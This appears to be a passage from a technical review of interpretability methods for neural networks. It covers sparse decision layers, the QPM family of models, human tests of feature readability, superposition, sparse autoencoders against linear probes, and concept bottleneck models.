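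The researchers asked crowd workers to predict such a network's behaviour. In each task, workers saw visualizations of five features that the decision layer uses for some class, along with the features' weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. An answer was correct if the network gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the hidden class. Up to five people did each task, and the researchers combined their answers by a vote weighted by confidence.

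The combined answers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy with the sparse layer was still 57.3% when the correct photograph showed something from a different class, so people were not simply working out the class and looking for an example of it.

The gap is large, but part of it may come from how the researchers chose the five features, which they drew at random from those with at least 5% of the largest weight. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, while the dense layer had 2,048 to draw from, so workers probably saw a much smaller part of the dense calculation. Showing them the features with the five largest dense weights might have helped a little, but it would hardly have closed the gap, since the adversarially trained network's dense layer reaches only 29% accuracy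 with its ten largest weights alone.

The network's low accuracy in this experiment is a more serious limitation. Its sparse version classified 57.65% of test images correctly, about 16 points less than the ordinary ResNet-50 with a dense layer. Making the layer sparse accounts for only 3.6 of those points. The other 12.8 come from adversarial training, which lowered the dense network's accuracy from 74.0% to 61.2%. Citing the 63% success rate alongside the two-point loss on ImageNet is therefore misleading, because no single network achieved both. For these image classifiers, limiting decisions to a short list of features reduced accuracy much less than making the features look recognisable in visualizations.

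The task was also easier than predicting a full classification, because the researchers chose the three photographs from well-separated levels of probability and participants did not have to choose among 1,000 classes. Predicting a model's output is also only part of overseeing it, as the experiments with apartment prices showed.

### Finding faults

The debugging tests come closer to what a designer would want to do. Wong and colleagues began with Toxic-BERT, a classifier of online comments already known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Other researchers had needed comments labelled by the groups they mention to measure this bias, but Wong and colleagues did not. For each feature in the sparse layer, they made a word cloud of the words they estimated raised or lowered it most. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds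 for features that count towards toxicity, but only 7.5% of those for the ten largest features of the dense layer, where a designer could easily have missed the problem.

They then examined Debiased-BERT, a version trained to remove the bias. Identity words no longer counted towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against it. The training appeared to have reversed the bias. To check this, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version had classified correctly, and it then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic.

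With its original dense layer, Debiased-BERT classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic, so the original network had the fault too, though somewhat less strongly. The exact figures need care because the three examples that Wong and colleagues print were already borderline, with toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52 that fell by 0.03 to 0.06. The researchers also give no figure for adding a neutral word, which would show how much of the effect comes from lengthening the comment.

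Another test used the word clouds to change a classifier's verdict on film reviews. The researchers found a word in a positive review that raised a feature supporting the positive verdict, and replaced it with a random word that lowered the same feature. Replacing "marvel" with "failure", for example, lowered one review's score from 0.73 to 0.31. The replacements reversed the verdict 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense layer. Reversing the verdict is correct in a case like this, since a review that calls a film a failure is negative. The test shows that a single readable feature has more control over the result when the layer is sparse.

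For ImageNet, crowd workers looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature and described what the photographs had in common. They identified a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. The test used an ordinary ResNet-50, so people can understand some of its features from photographs even if visualizations of them are hard to read. Some of the patterns were in the surroundings rather than the object, such as water for snorkels and chain-link fences for ballplayers. When the researchers pasted water or a fence into pictures of other things, the sparse model's prediction consistently changed to "snorkel" or "ballplayer", while the dense model's did so only in some cases.

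The last test traced mistakes to individual features. For each misclassified image, the researchers calculated how much every feature favoured the wrong class over the right one. If the right answer in the earlier worked example is B, feature 1 is the main culprit, and setting it to zero changes A's lead from 0.7 to −0.7, so B wins. Removing a single feature in this way corrected 26% of the mistakes of the adversarially trained network with a sparse layer. (The main text of the paper gives a figure of over 30%.)

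Crowd workers then saw some of these images, without knowing the right or wrong class, alongside visualizations of two features, the one that most favoured the wrong class and the one that most favoured the right class. They judged that the wrong-class feature was present in the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature, and in 60% of cases they found it a better match than the right-class feature. In one example, the network had predicted maracas because something in the image had red tips. A designer who knows this can add training photographs of maracas without red tips.

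These tests support a modest claim about debugging, which doesn't require a fully transparent network. Finding one serious fault quickly is useful to a designer, even if many features remain unexplained.

### What the sparse layer leaves unexplained

Making the decision layer sparse leaves the feature extractor as opaque as before. People infer that a feature detects red tips from visualizations or example photographs, which are post hoc explanations. Even if the feature responds to red tips in those pictures, it might respond to something else in others.

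How much the sparse layer reveals also depends on how it is used. If a company replaces the dense layer with the sparse one, the list of features and weights describes the system it runs. If it keeps the dense layer and studies the sparse one to understand it, the sparse model is a post hoc explanation of the original, and Rudin's objection applies. The two models share an extractor but weight its features differently. In the toxicity test, the fault carried over to the dense model in most cases, but in the photograph test it did so only sometimes. A designer who finds a fault in the sparse model therefore has good reason to suspect it in the dense one, but needs to check for it there.

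### Five features per class

Twenty or thirty features per class is still a lot to hold in mind, and on ImageNet the full list across all classes has more than 20,000 entries. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much sparser model, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, which picks 50 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features and assigns exactly five of them to each class. Assigned features have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0, so the logit for a class is the sum of its five features.

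The method chooses the features and the assignments together, by solving

$$\max_{w,\,s}\ \sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d - \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} + \sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

The unknowns are all 0 or 1, with $s_d$ equal to 1 if the model keeps feature $d$ and $w_{cd}$ equal to 1 if class $c$ uses it. The number $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between feature $d$ and membership of class $c$ in the training images, so the first sum rewards assigning features to classes they correlate with. The second sum penalises keeping two features that are very similar, measured by $r_{dd'}$. The third favours features that respond to a small part of the image, since these have a higher $b_d$. The problem is called quadratic because it multiplies unknowns together. Further conditions require that the model keep 50 features in total, that each class use five, and that no two classes use the same five.

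Finding an exact solution is infeasible, so the researchers relax some of the conditions. Their solver takes under four hours for a dataset of 200 bird species and about 11 hours for ImageNet. Three days of computing on the bird data improved the solution by 0.5% but did not make the model more accurate.

The limit of 50 features in total is as important as the limit of five per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that with a newer set of trained weights for the same network, a sparse layer with an average of 1.1 features per class reaches 66% on ImageNet. This works because many of those features already detect a single class. Saying that the network predicts "husky" because its husky feature is active does not explain the prediction. This is nearly the trivial division, in which the logits themselves serve as the features. With 50 features for 1,000 classes and five per class, each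 feature has to serve 100 classes on average, so it has to represent something that classes share.

A sparse decision layer lets people compare classes directly. In one QPM, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four of their five features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The model should therefore confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden, and in the researchers' examples it does. Someone inspecting the model before deployment could have predicted this weakness without seeing any mistakes.

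### Where the accuracy comes from

After fixing the assignments, Norrenbrock and colleagues retrain the extractor for 40 passes through the data so that the features adapt to their assigned classes. The table compares QPM with the dense network, a five-feature layer produced by Wong and colleagues' solver, and the SLDD-Model, an earlier method from Norrenbrock's group. The SLDD-Model also uses that solver to choose its features and weights, but then retrains the extractor.

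| Model | Features per class | Extractor retrained afterwards | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 2,048 | – | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net | 5 | no | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | yes | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| QPM | 5 | yes | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

(The dense network is a different trained copy from the one in the original experiments, which is why its ImageNet accuracy is 76.1% rather than 74.0%.)

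With a fixed extractor, reducing the decision layer to five features per class lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 points. The SLDD-Model recovers most of that loss while limited to 50 features in total, compared with the 1,627 used by the elastic-net layer. The quadratic program adds another 1.5 points. Most of QPM's accuracy at this level of sparsity therefore seems to come from retraining the extractor, and less of it from choosing the features well.

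QPM's extractor and decision layer are harder to study separately, because the features adapt to a particular set of assignments and the two parts depend on each other by design. Wong and colleagues can attach a dense or a sparse layer to the same extractor and compare the results, because their features don't change. The weights in QPM's decision layer are all 0 or 1, which leaves nothing to adjust there, so the extractor has to separate a Doberman from a Rottweiler. The decision layer is simpler than in the original network, but the extractor, which nobody can read, now does some of its work.

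QPM's explanation of its own decision layer is still exact, so a hospital using QPM could rely on the list of five features as a description of the system's last step. The same list would be poor evidence about the ResNet-50 that QPM started from, because that network's features were different. QPM therefore shows that people can build an accurate network with a very simple decision layer, but not that ordinary networks already contain one. Norrenbrock and colleagues also acknowledge that QPM learns polysemantic features, so a shared feature may not stand for one shared concept.

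### CHiQPM and groups of similar classes

In QPM, pairs of classes that differ in a single feature are rare. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition that creates more of them. It finds pairs of classes that are similar in the dense network and requires the solution to contain at least that many pairs that share four of their five features. In the standard setting, there is one such pair for every two classes.

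If the features the model uses for two bird species differ only in one for a red eye, the usual training loss acts almost entirely on that feature, which may then start to respond to other things about the red-eyed species. CHiQPM therefore adds a loss term that favours high values for all five features of the correct class and low values for the rest. On the bird data, this term left accuracy unchanged and raised a measure of how well the features match human descriptions from 3.0 to 3.8. The model also replaces negative feature values with zero, so a feature can only count in favour of a class.

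CHiQPM reached 85.3% on birds, 91.9% on cars and 75.3% on ImageNet, 0.8 points below the dense network. Within this family of models, tighter conditions on the decision layer have not come with lower accuracy. But the newer models also have better training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the conditions.

CHiQPM can also return several answers when a single answer would be too uncertain. If a photograph shows a black bird whose eye is hard to see, for example, the model can return the group of black bird species that share the clearly visible features. The user chooses how often the group must contain the right answer, and the method uses images with known labels to set the group size. At 90% on the bird data, the average group has 1.7 species, against 1.3 for a standard method that ignores the features. At 95%, the averages are 9.1 and 2.4. CHiQPM's groups make more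 sense to a person because their members resemble each other, but they are much less precise at the 95% setting.

### DINO-QPM and frozen extractors

Large vision models trained on unlabelled images now provide features for many tasks, and retraining them for each task is expensive. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) leaves one of these models, DINOv2, unchanged. DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small trained network, the adapter, turns each patch's numbers into new features, and DINO-QPM averages each feature over all the patches in the image. The quadratic program then selects 50 of the averaged features and assigns five to each class. This averaging lets the researchers show exactly which parts of an image contributed to each feature.

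| Model | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on DINOv2 | 87.9% | 91.7% |
| Adapter with a dense decision layer | 78.1% | 92.9% |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3% | 94.0% |

DINO-QPM is more accurate than both dense baselines, but this doesn't mean that sparsity improves accuracy. The linear probe has no adapter, so it can't transform the features before combining them. It also did worse here than in the original work on DINOv2, which used a more generous set-up with features from several layers. The dense version of the adapter is a weak baseline on birds, about ten points below the linear probe. Accuracy also rose considerably when Zimmermann and colleagues strengthened a penalty on scattered activity in the feature maps during the final stage of training. That penalty probably explains some of DINO-QPM's advantage over its dense version. The results support a narrower conclusion, that limiting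 each class to five features reduces accuracy little or not at all on these two datasets. The researchers did not test the method on ImageNet.

In DINO-QPM, 95% of the activity behind a prediction fell on the bird rather than the background, compared with 43% for the linear probe. But a high score is reassuring only if the model uses the map to make its prediction. A variant of DINO-QPM that predicts from DINOv2's summary of the whole image scored 99%, even though its maps have no direct connection to its predictions.

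DINO-QPM restores some of the independence that QPM gave up. The large model stays the same whatever the decision layer looks like, so researchers can study it once and use it for many tasks. But the adapter, which is as much a part of the extractor as DINOv2 is, still changes to fit the assignments. The method also depends heavily on the frozen model's features. On birds, accuracy was 88.3% with the medium-sized DINOv2, 86.5% with a larger one and 83.4% with a smaller one. It was 37.1% with the original DINO, an older model whose patches carry little information about the image as a whole.

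## Can the features a network has learned be given meanings?

A short list of learned features helps only someone who knows what those features respond to. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers label them afterwards. The labels often fit the images that activate a feature most strongly, but they fit other images much less well. Many features also respond to several unrelated things. More accurate image networks have not proved easier to interpret, and some signs suggest they are harder. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known method for separating the meanings mixed together in a feature, produce units that people can often describe, but these units have rarely beaten much simpler tools in practical tests.

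### Three ways to label a feature

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that give the feature its highest values. If they all show birds, "bird" is the obvious label, but it may be wrong. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that the top photographs for a feature that responds to feathers would probably show birds too. A person looking at them couldn't tell whether the feature responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind. (This is Roland Zimmermann. Robert Zimmermann led the work on DINO-QPM.)

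Feature visualization, which Wong and colleagues used, avoids this problem in principle, because the picture contains only what raises the feature's value. But the picture can be hard to recognise, and it depends on settings such as how long the process runs and how strongly it rewards variety. Without a reward for variety, a feature that responds to both cat faces and car fronts might produce only pictures of cats. Zimmermann and colleagues had to tune these settings for each unit, because the best values sometimes differed even within a layer.

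The third method, Network Dissection, replaces human judgement with a collection of photographs in which people have already outlined concepts pixel by pixel. It labels a feature with a concept if the area where the feature is active overlaps enough with the concept's outlines. David Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 and ranked four networks by how many of their units matched a concept. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that it can only find concepts outlined in its collection. If nobody has outlined red tips, the feature behind the maracas mistake gets no label or a misleading one, even though people recognised it easily.

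A label from any of these methods is a hypothesis about how the feature behaves on images nobody has looked at yet. Researchers can test it by checking whether people who have studied the feature can predict that behaviour.

### How well people read units in nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on nine image networks. They thought larger networks might be easier to interpret, because each unit is less likely to serve several functions when a network has more units. The smallest network was GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For two of the designs, the nine included both a version trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and a version trained on 400 million images from the web.

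The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network. In each trial, a person saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit and nine from the opposite extreme. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second version, feature visualizations replaced the 18 reference photographs. The analysis used 76,000 responses.

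When shown photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to how well people did. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. When shown visualizations, people did worse on every network tested, and their scores tended to fall as the networks became more accurate.

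These results do not fully support the abstract's description of modern networks as "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy". Only the visualizations showed a decline, and researchers had developed that method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues retuned the method's most important settings for the other networks but kept the rest. However, they designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller decline with photographs.

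The 80% figure also overstates how readable the units are, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with test photographs from the 99th percentile. These photographs still activate the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does, but people's scores dropped sharply, and with visualizations they fell nearly to chance. Scores dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were easiest to read at the extremes were not reliably the ones that stayed readable. A decision layer uses a feature's value on every photograph, so a label that works only for the top 1% explains a small part of what the feature contributes.

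Colin and colleagues later found a flaw in the test. They replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with nine from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating ones. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and this transformer scored 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 scores lower than the transformer, at 23 points above against about 27. The baselines differ by more than most of the networks' original scores did, so those scores can't rank networks that are only a few points apart.

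### Three concepts in two dimensions

People struggle with these tests partly because many features are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A network may develop such features because it has fewer units than things to represent.

Suppose a layer has two units and the network must represent three concepts: feathers, wheels and writing. It can't give each concept its own unit, but it can give each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Feathers get (1, 0), wheels get (−0.5, 0.87) and writing gets (−0.5, −0.87). To detect wheels in an image, a later layer multiplies the two unit values by the two numbers for wheels, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

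| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for feathers | Reading for wheels | Reading for writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feathers and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. Each concept is read accurately when it appears alone. When two appear together, they interfere and each reading is halved, and when all three appear, they cancel out. This interference does little harm if feathers, wheels and writing rarely appear in the same photograph. But a person who looks only at unit 1 sees −0.5 for both wheels and writing, and can't tell which is present.

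Superposition makes units polysemantic, but it isn't the only cause. A unit that activates for both feathers and wheels is polysemantic even if neither concept is represented anywhere else in the network.

### Why sparse decision layers leave mixed features in place

A sparse decision layer of the kind Wong and colleagues fitted can't make features less polysemantic, because it leaves the extractor unchanged. QPM retrains the extractor after assigning five features to each class, but its features are still polysemantic. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design does rule out superposition in the final features, because each class adds up its five features with a weight of 1 and so can't recover a concept from an overlapping combination of many features.

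Training constrains each feature only loosely. A feature has to be active whenever the image shows one of its assigned classes, but it can do this by responding to either feathers or wheels, rather than to something the classes share. Suppose one feature serves both a gull and a pickup truck. A photograph of the gull activates all five of the gull's features, including the one it shares with the truck. If active features have a value of 1 and the rest 0, the gull's logit is 5 and the truck's is 1. The truck's logit should be 0, but the gull's is so much higher that the error hardly affects the training loss, so training does little to separate the two meanings.

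On ImageNet, each feature is used for about 100 classes, and Norrenbrock and colleagues doubt that a person could name one concept that matters equally to all those classes. Some features may therefore look polysemantic only because people have no word for what the features detect.

### How MonoQPM splits features

MonoQPM splits each feature of a finished QPM into separate concepts without retraining the network. For each feature, it collects the correctly classified training photographs from the classes that use the feature. For each photograph, it measures how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active, then reduces these measurements to a single number, using the combination that best separates the classes. It then fits one or more bell curves to these numbers, each counting as one concept, and keeps the number of curves that best balances fit and simplicity.

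In one feature from the bird data, the method found two concepts, which separated white seabirds from sparrows. It assigns a concept to a class if that concept's curve covers at least half of an even share of the class's photographs. With two curves, an even share is 50%, so the threshold is 25%. For the parakeet auklet, 66% of the photographs fell under the seabird curve and 34% under the sparrow curve, so the class received both concepts.

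When the network classifies a new photograph, MonoQPM finds the class with the highest logit among those that share the feature and treats that class's concept as the one present. The feature then stops contributing to classes linked only to its other concepts. In the gull example, the truck's logit falls from 1 to 0. The top prediction never changes, so accuracy stays the same, and any benefit must appear in the classes below it.

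Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore measured prediction sets, which are lists of classes that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, like the groups that CHiQPM returns. Their main method adds classes, from most to least probable, until the total probability passes a threshold. This method is sensitive to interference because small leftover probabilities on many unlikely classes make the list longer. On ImageNet, lists that contain the right class 88% of the time shrank to 66% of their original size.

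That result is for one coverage rate, while the table shows the average number of wrong classes on the list across all rates (lower is better). The "simple clustering" column comes from a cruder method that groups classes with similar weights in the original dense decision layer, splitting each feature into two on average.

| Dataset | Dense network | QPM | Simple clustering | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
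| Birds | 2.05 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Cars | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Birds and cars | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 5.49 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 |

Splitting features removes all of QPM's disadvantage on the smaller datasets. On ImageNet it removes about a fifth of the wrong classes, but the lists still contain three times as many as the dense network's. The gain is smaller when the lists instead include every class above a fixed probability, with the ImageNet figure falling only from 9.73 to 9.33, compared with 2.15 for the dense network. QPM came within two points of the dense network's accuracy on ImageNet, but its second and third guesses are evidently much worse, a drawback of sparsity that accuracy doesn't measure.

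Simple clustering achieves most of the same improvement without using information about how the features behave. The shorter lists are therefore good evidence that treating dissimilar classes separately helps, but weaker evidence that MonoQPM has found the concepts the network uses.

To test that more directly, the researchers trained QPMs on a mixed dataset of 200 bird species and 196 car models. The two groups have almost nothing in common except colour, so a feature used for both almost certainly mixes at least two concepts. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in every such feature, in all three network designs of the main comparison, although its input didn't specify which classes were birds and which were cars. But this case is easy because birds and cars produce very different activity throughout a network. In harder cases, nobody knows the right answer. For example, MonoQPM split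 some features into two groups of birds, but the researchers acknowledge that these features might respond to the eye in all of them. The earlier layers record much else about a photograph, so two clear clusters there don't prove that the feature has two meanings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

MonoQPM can split features one at a time because QPM has only 50 of them and no superposition. In an ordinary network, a concept may be spread over many units, and splitting any one of them would not recover it. The usual tool for this situation is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity in terms of a much larger set of units. If $x$ is the activity of the layer, the autoencoder computes

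$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \quad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ has one entry for each unit in the dictionary, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one of those units. $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild $x$ by adding up the directions of the active units. Training minimises

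$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises activity in $z$ and drives most entries to exactly zero, just as the absolute penalty in the elastic net drove weights to zero. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this variant to a network trained on recordings of brain activity.

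In the example with two units and three concepts, the ideal dictionary has three entries, one for each direction. If the constants are zero and the same directions are used to encode and decode, an image with feathers gives $z = (1, 0, 0)$, which rebuilds the original activity perfectly. An image with feathers and wheels gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The autoencoder identifies the right two concepts but rebuilds them at half their strength. An autoencoder can therefore make a layer easier to read and still lose information that the network uses.

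The training objective rewards good reconstruction with few active units. It doesn't measure whether people can understand those units, so that has to be tested separately.

### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues tested this on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, trained on very large collections for general use: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions. For each of the larger networks, the autoencoder had 7,680 dictionary units, 38 of which were active for any one image patch.

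Participants studied a unit through example photographs, heat maps of where it was active, and a feature visualization. One group then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the unit to be active. Unlike in the earlier test, they could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong photograph. Another group described the unit in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses. On the clicking task, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same unit were.

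| Network | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate units in every network well above chance, so many of these units evidently have meanings that people can use. But people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have found the right meaning. They felt most confident about DINOv2's units, which had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement.

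All four foundation models scored below the labelled network of the same size. Colin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that readability does not trade off against capability, because it did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three tasks. That is weak evidence. Every correlation for classifying photographs and for marking out the objects in them was negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, and six networks are too few to establish or rule out a trade-off of that size.

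DINOv3 is better evidence against a strict trade-off. It is one of the most capable networks in the study, and people located its units much more accurately than DINOv2's. Its training explicitly encourages features that respond to small regions, and across the six networks, more local features were also more readable. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found none. If locality makes features more readable, researchers can train for readability directly, but nobody has yet measured how this affects accuracy when everything else is held equal.

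### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Even a unit with a clear meaning may reveal little about what a network has learned. One way to check is to train an autoencoder on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Autoencoders trained on language networks have too many units for people to check, so they are commonly judged by automatic scores of how well a short description of a unit predicts when it will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not separate trained networks from random ones.

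A likely explanation is that a random network still turns different words into different activity. An autoencoder could find a unit for the word "river" in that activity, and "the word river" would describe it accurately, but the structure would come from the text rather than from training. A high score therefore shows that a description fits its unit, but not that the unit is part of anything the network learned to do. Running the same control on image networks would show how much of people's success at the clicking task depends on training.

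### Comparing autoencoders with linear probes

If autoencoders find the concepts a network uses, those concepts should be useful for something. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this with linear probes on language models. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about pieces of text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. An ordinary probe predicted the answer from the model's raw activity, while an autoencoder probe used only the 16 or 128 dictionary units whose activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

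The researchers expected the autoencoder probes to do best in difficult conditions, where relying on a few meaningful units might protect against learning accidental patterns. They tried small training sets, unbalanced answers, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. To keep the comparison fair, they used validation data to choose the best of several methods for each dataset, then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the final result. In normal conditions, this procedure chose autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them made the average result slightly worse. Adding them didn't meaningfully improve results with small training sets or unbalanced answers either. With wrong labels or changed test data, where validation can't guide the choice, the researchers compared the probes directly, and the ordinary probe did better.

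A label can fit every example used to write it and still mislead. A dictionary unit labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the unit didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Another label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was simply wrong, because the unit picked out text about Italy.

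Earlier work at the AI company Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the autoencoder probes use every word in a text while ordinary probes still used only the last one. The autoencoder probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine the words. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the alternative.

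Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result on a task of more practical importance, detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. They trained probes on some ways of disguising harmful requests and tested them on others. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A probe using a single dictionary unit couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 units could, but they did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. The team decided to give research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

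Both groups warn against concluding that autoencoders are useless. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give a probe only a small advantage, so worse results than ordinary probes don't prove that the units are wrong. The comparison also doesn't measure how well people can understand a probe. An ordinary probe puts a weight on every dimension of the model's activity, and a person can't interpret those weights directly, whereas someone can at least check a list of 16 described units. In these experiments, the more readable probes were somewhat less accurate, as were some of the additive models on tabular data.

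Smith and colleagues found the list useful for that kind of checking. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different sources, and the dictionary units showed that the two sets also differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team removed those differences before comparing the methods. This may have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned to detect the brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. They then found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, by running it over millions of words and looking at where it was most active, so the autoencoder had only made the flaw quicker to find.

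## Do networks built around named concepts or prototypes stay accurate?

Labels that researchers attach to learned features after training often fit badly. Researchers can instead choose the names first and train the network to fit them. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of training images. Both can come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks. However, some concept models are just as accurate when researchers replace the concepts with random words, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right.

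### From photograph to concepts to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into concept models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match people's labels for its concept. The resulting model has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \quad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores $\hat{c}$, and the label predictor $f$ computes the answer $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone.

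Suppose a model has to tell a scarlet tanager from a cardinal. Both are red, but the tanager has black wings and the cardinal has a crest. With invented numbers, and a linear decision layer as the label predictor, the calculation for a photograph of a tanager might be:

| Concept | Score | Weight for tanager | Weight for cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Black wings | 0.3 | 3 | −2 |
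| Crest | 0.4 | −2 | 3 |

The logits are 1.9 for the tanager and 2.4 for the cardinal, so the model gets the species wrong. A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black can change the score for black wings from 0.3 to 1. The logits become 4.0 and 1.0, and the model predicts a tanager. The sparse decision layers fitted to unnamed features don't allow this kind of correction, because nobody knows what the right value of an unnamed feature would be.

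Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that a finished concept predictor produces. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss}$$

With a small $\lambda$, the network can improve its species predictions at the expense of its concepts.

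They tested the models on photographs of the same 200 bird species that QPM's developers used, with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and on knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. The x-ray task was to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3 and is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Error on x-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
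| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On the birds, the joint model is 2.4 points behind the ordinary network. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison, because it also learned from the concept labels but did not have to predict from the concepts alone. The joint model is 3.7 points behind that network, and the independent model is almost eight points behind it.

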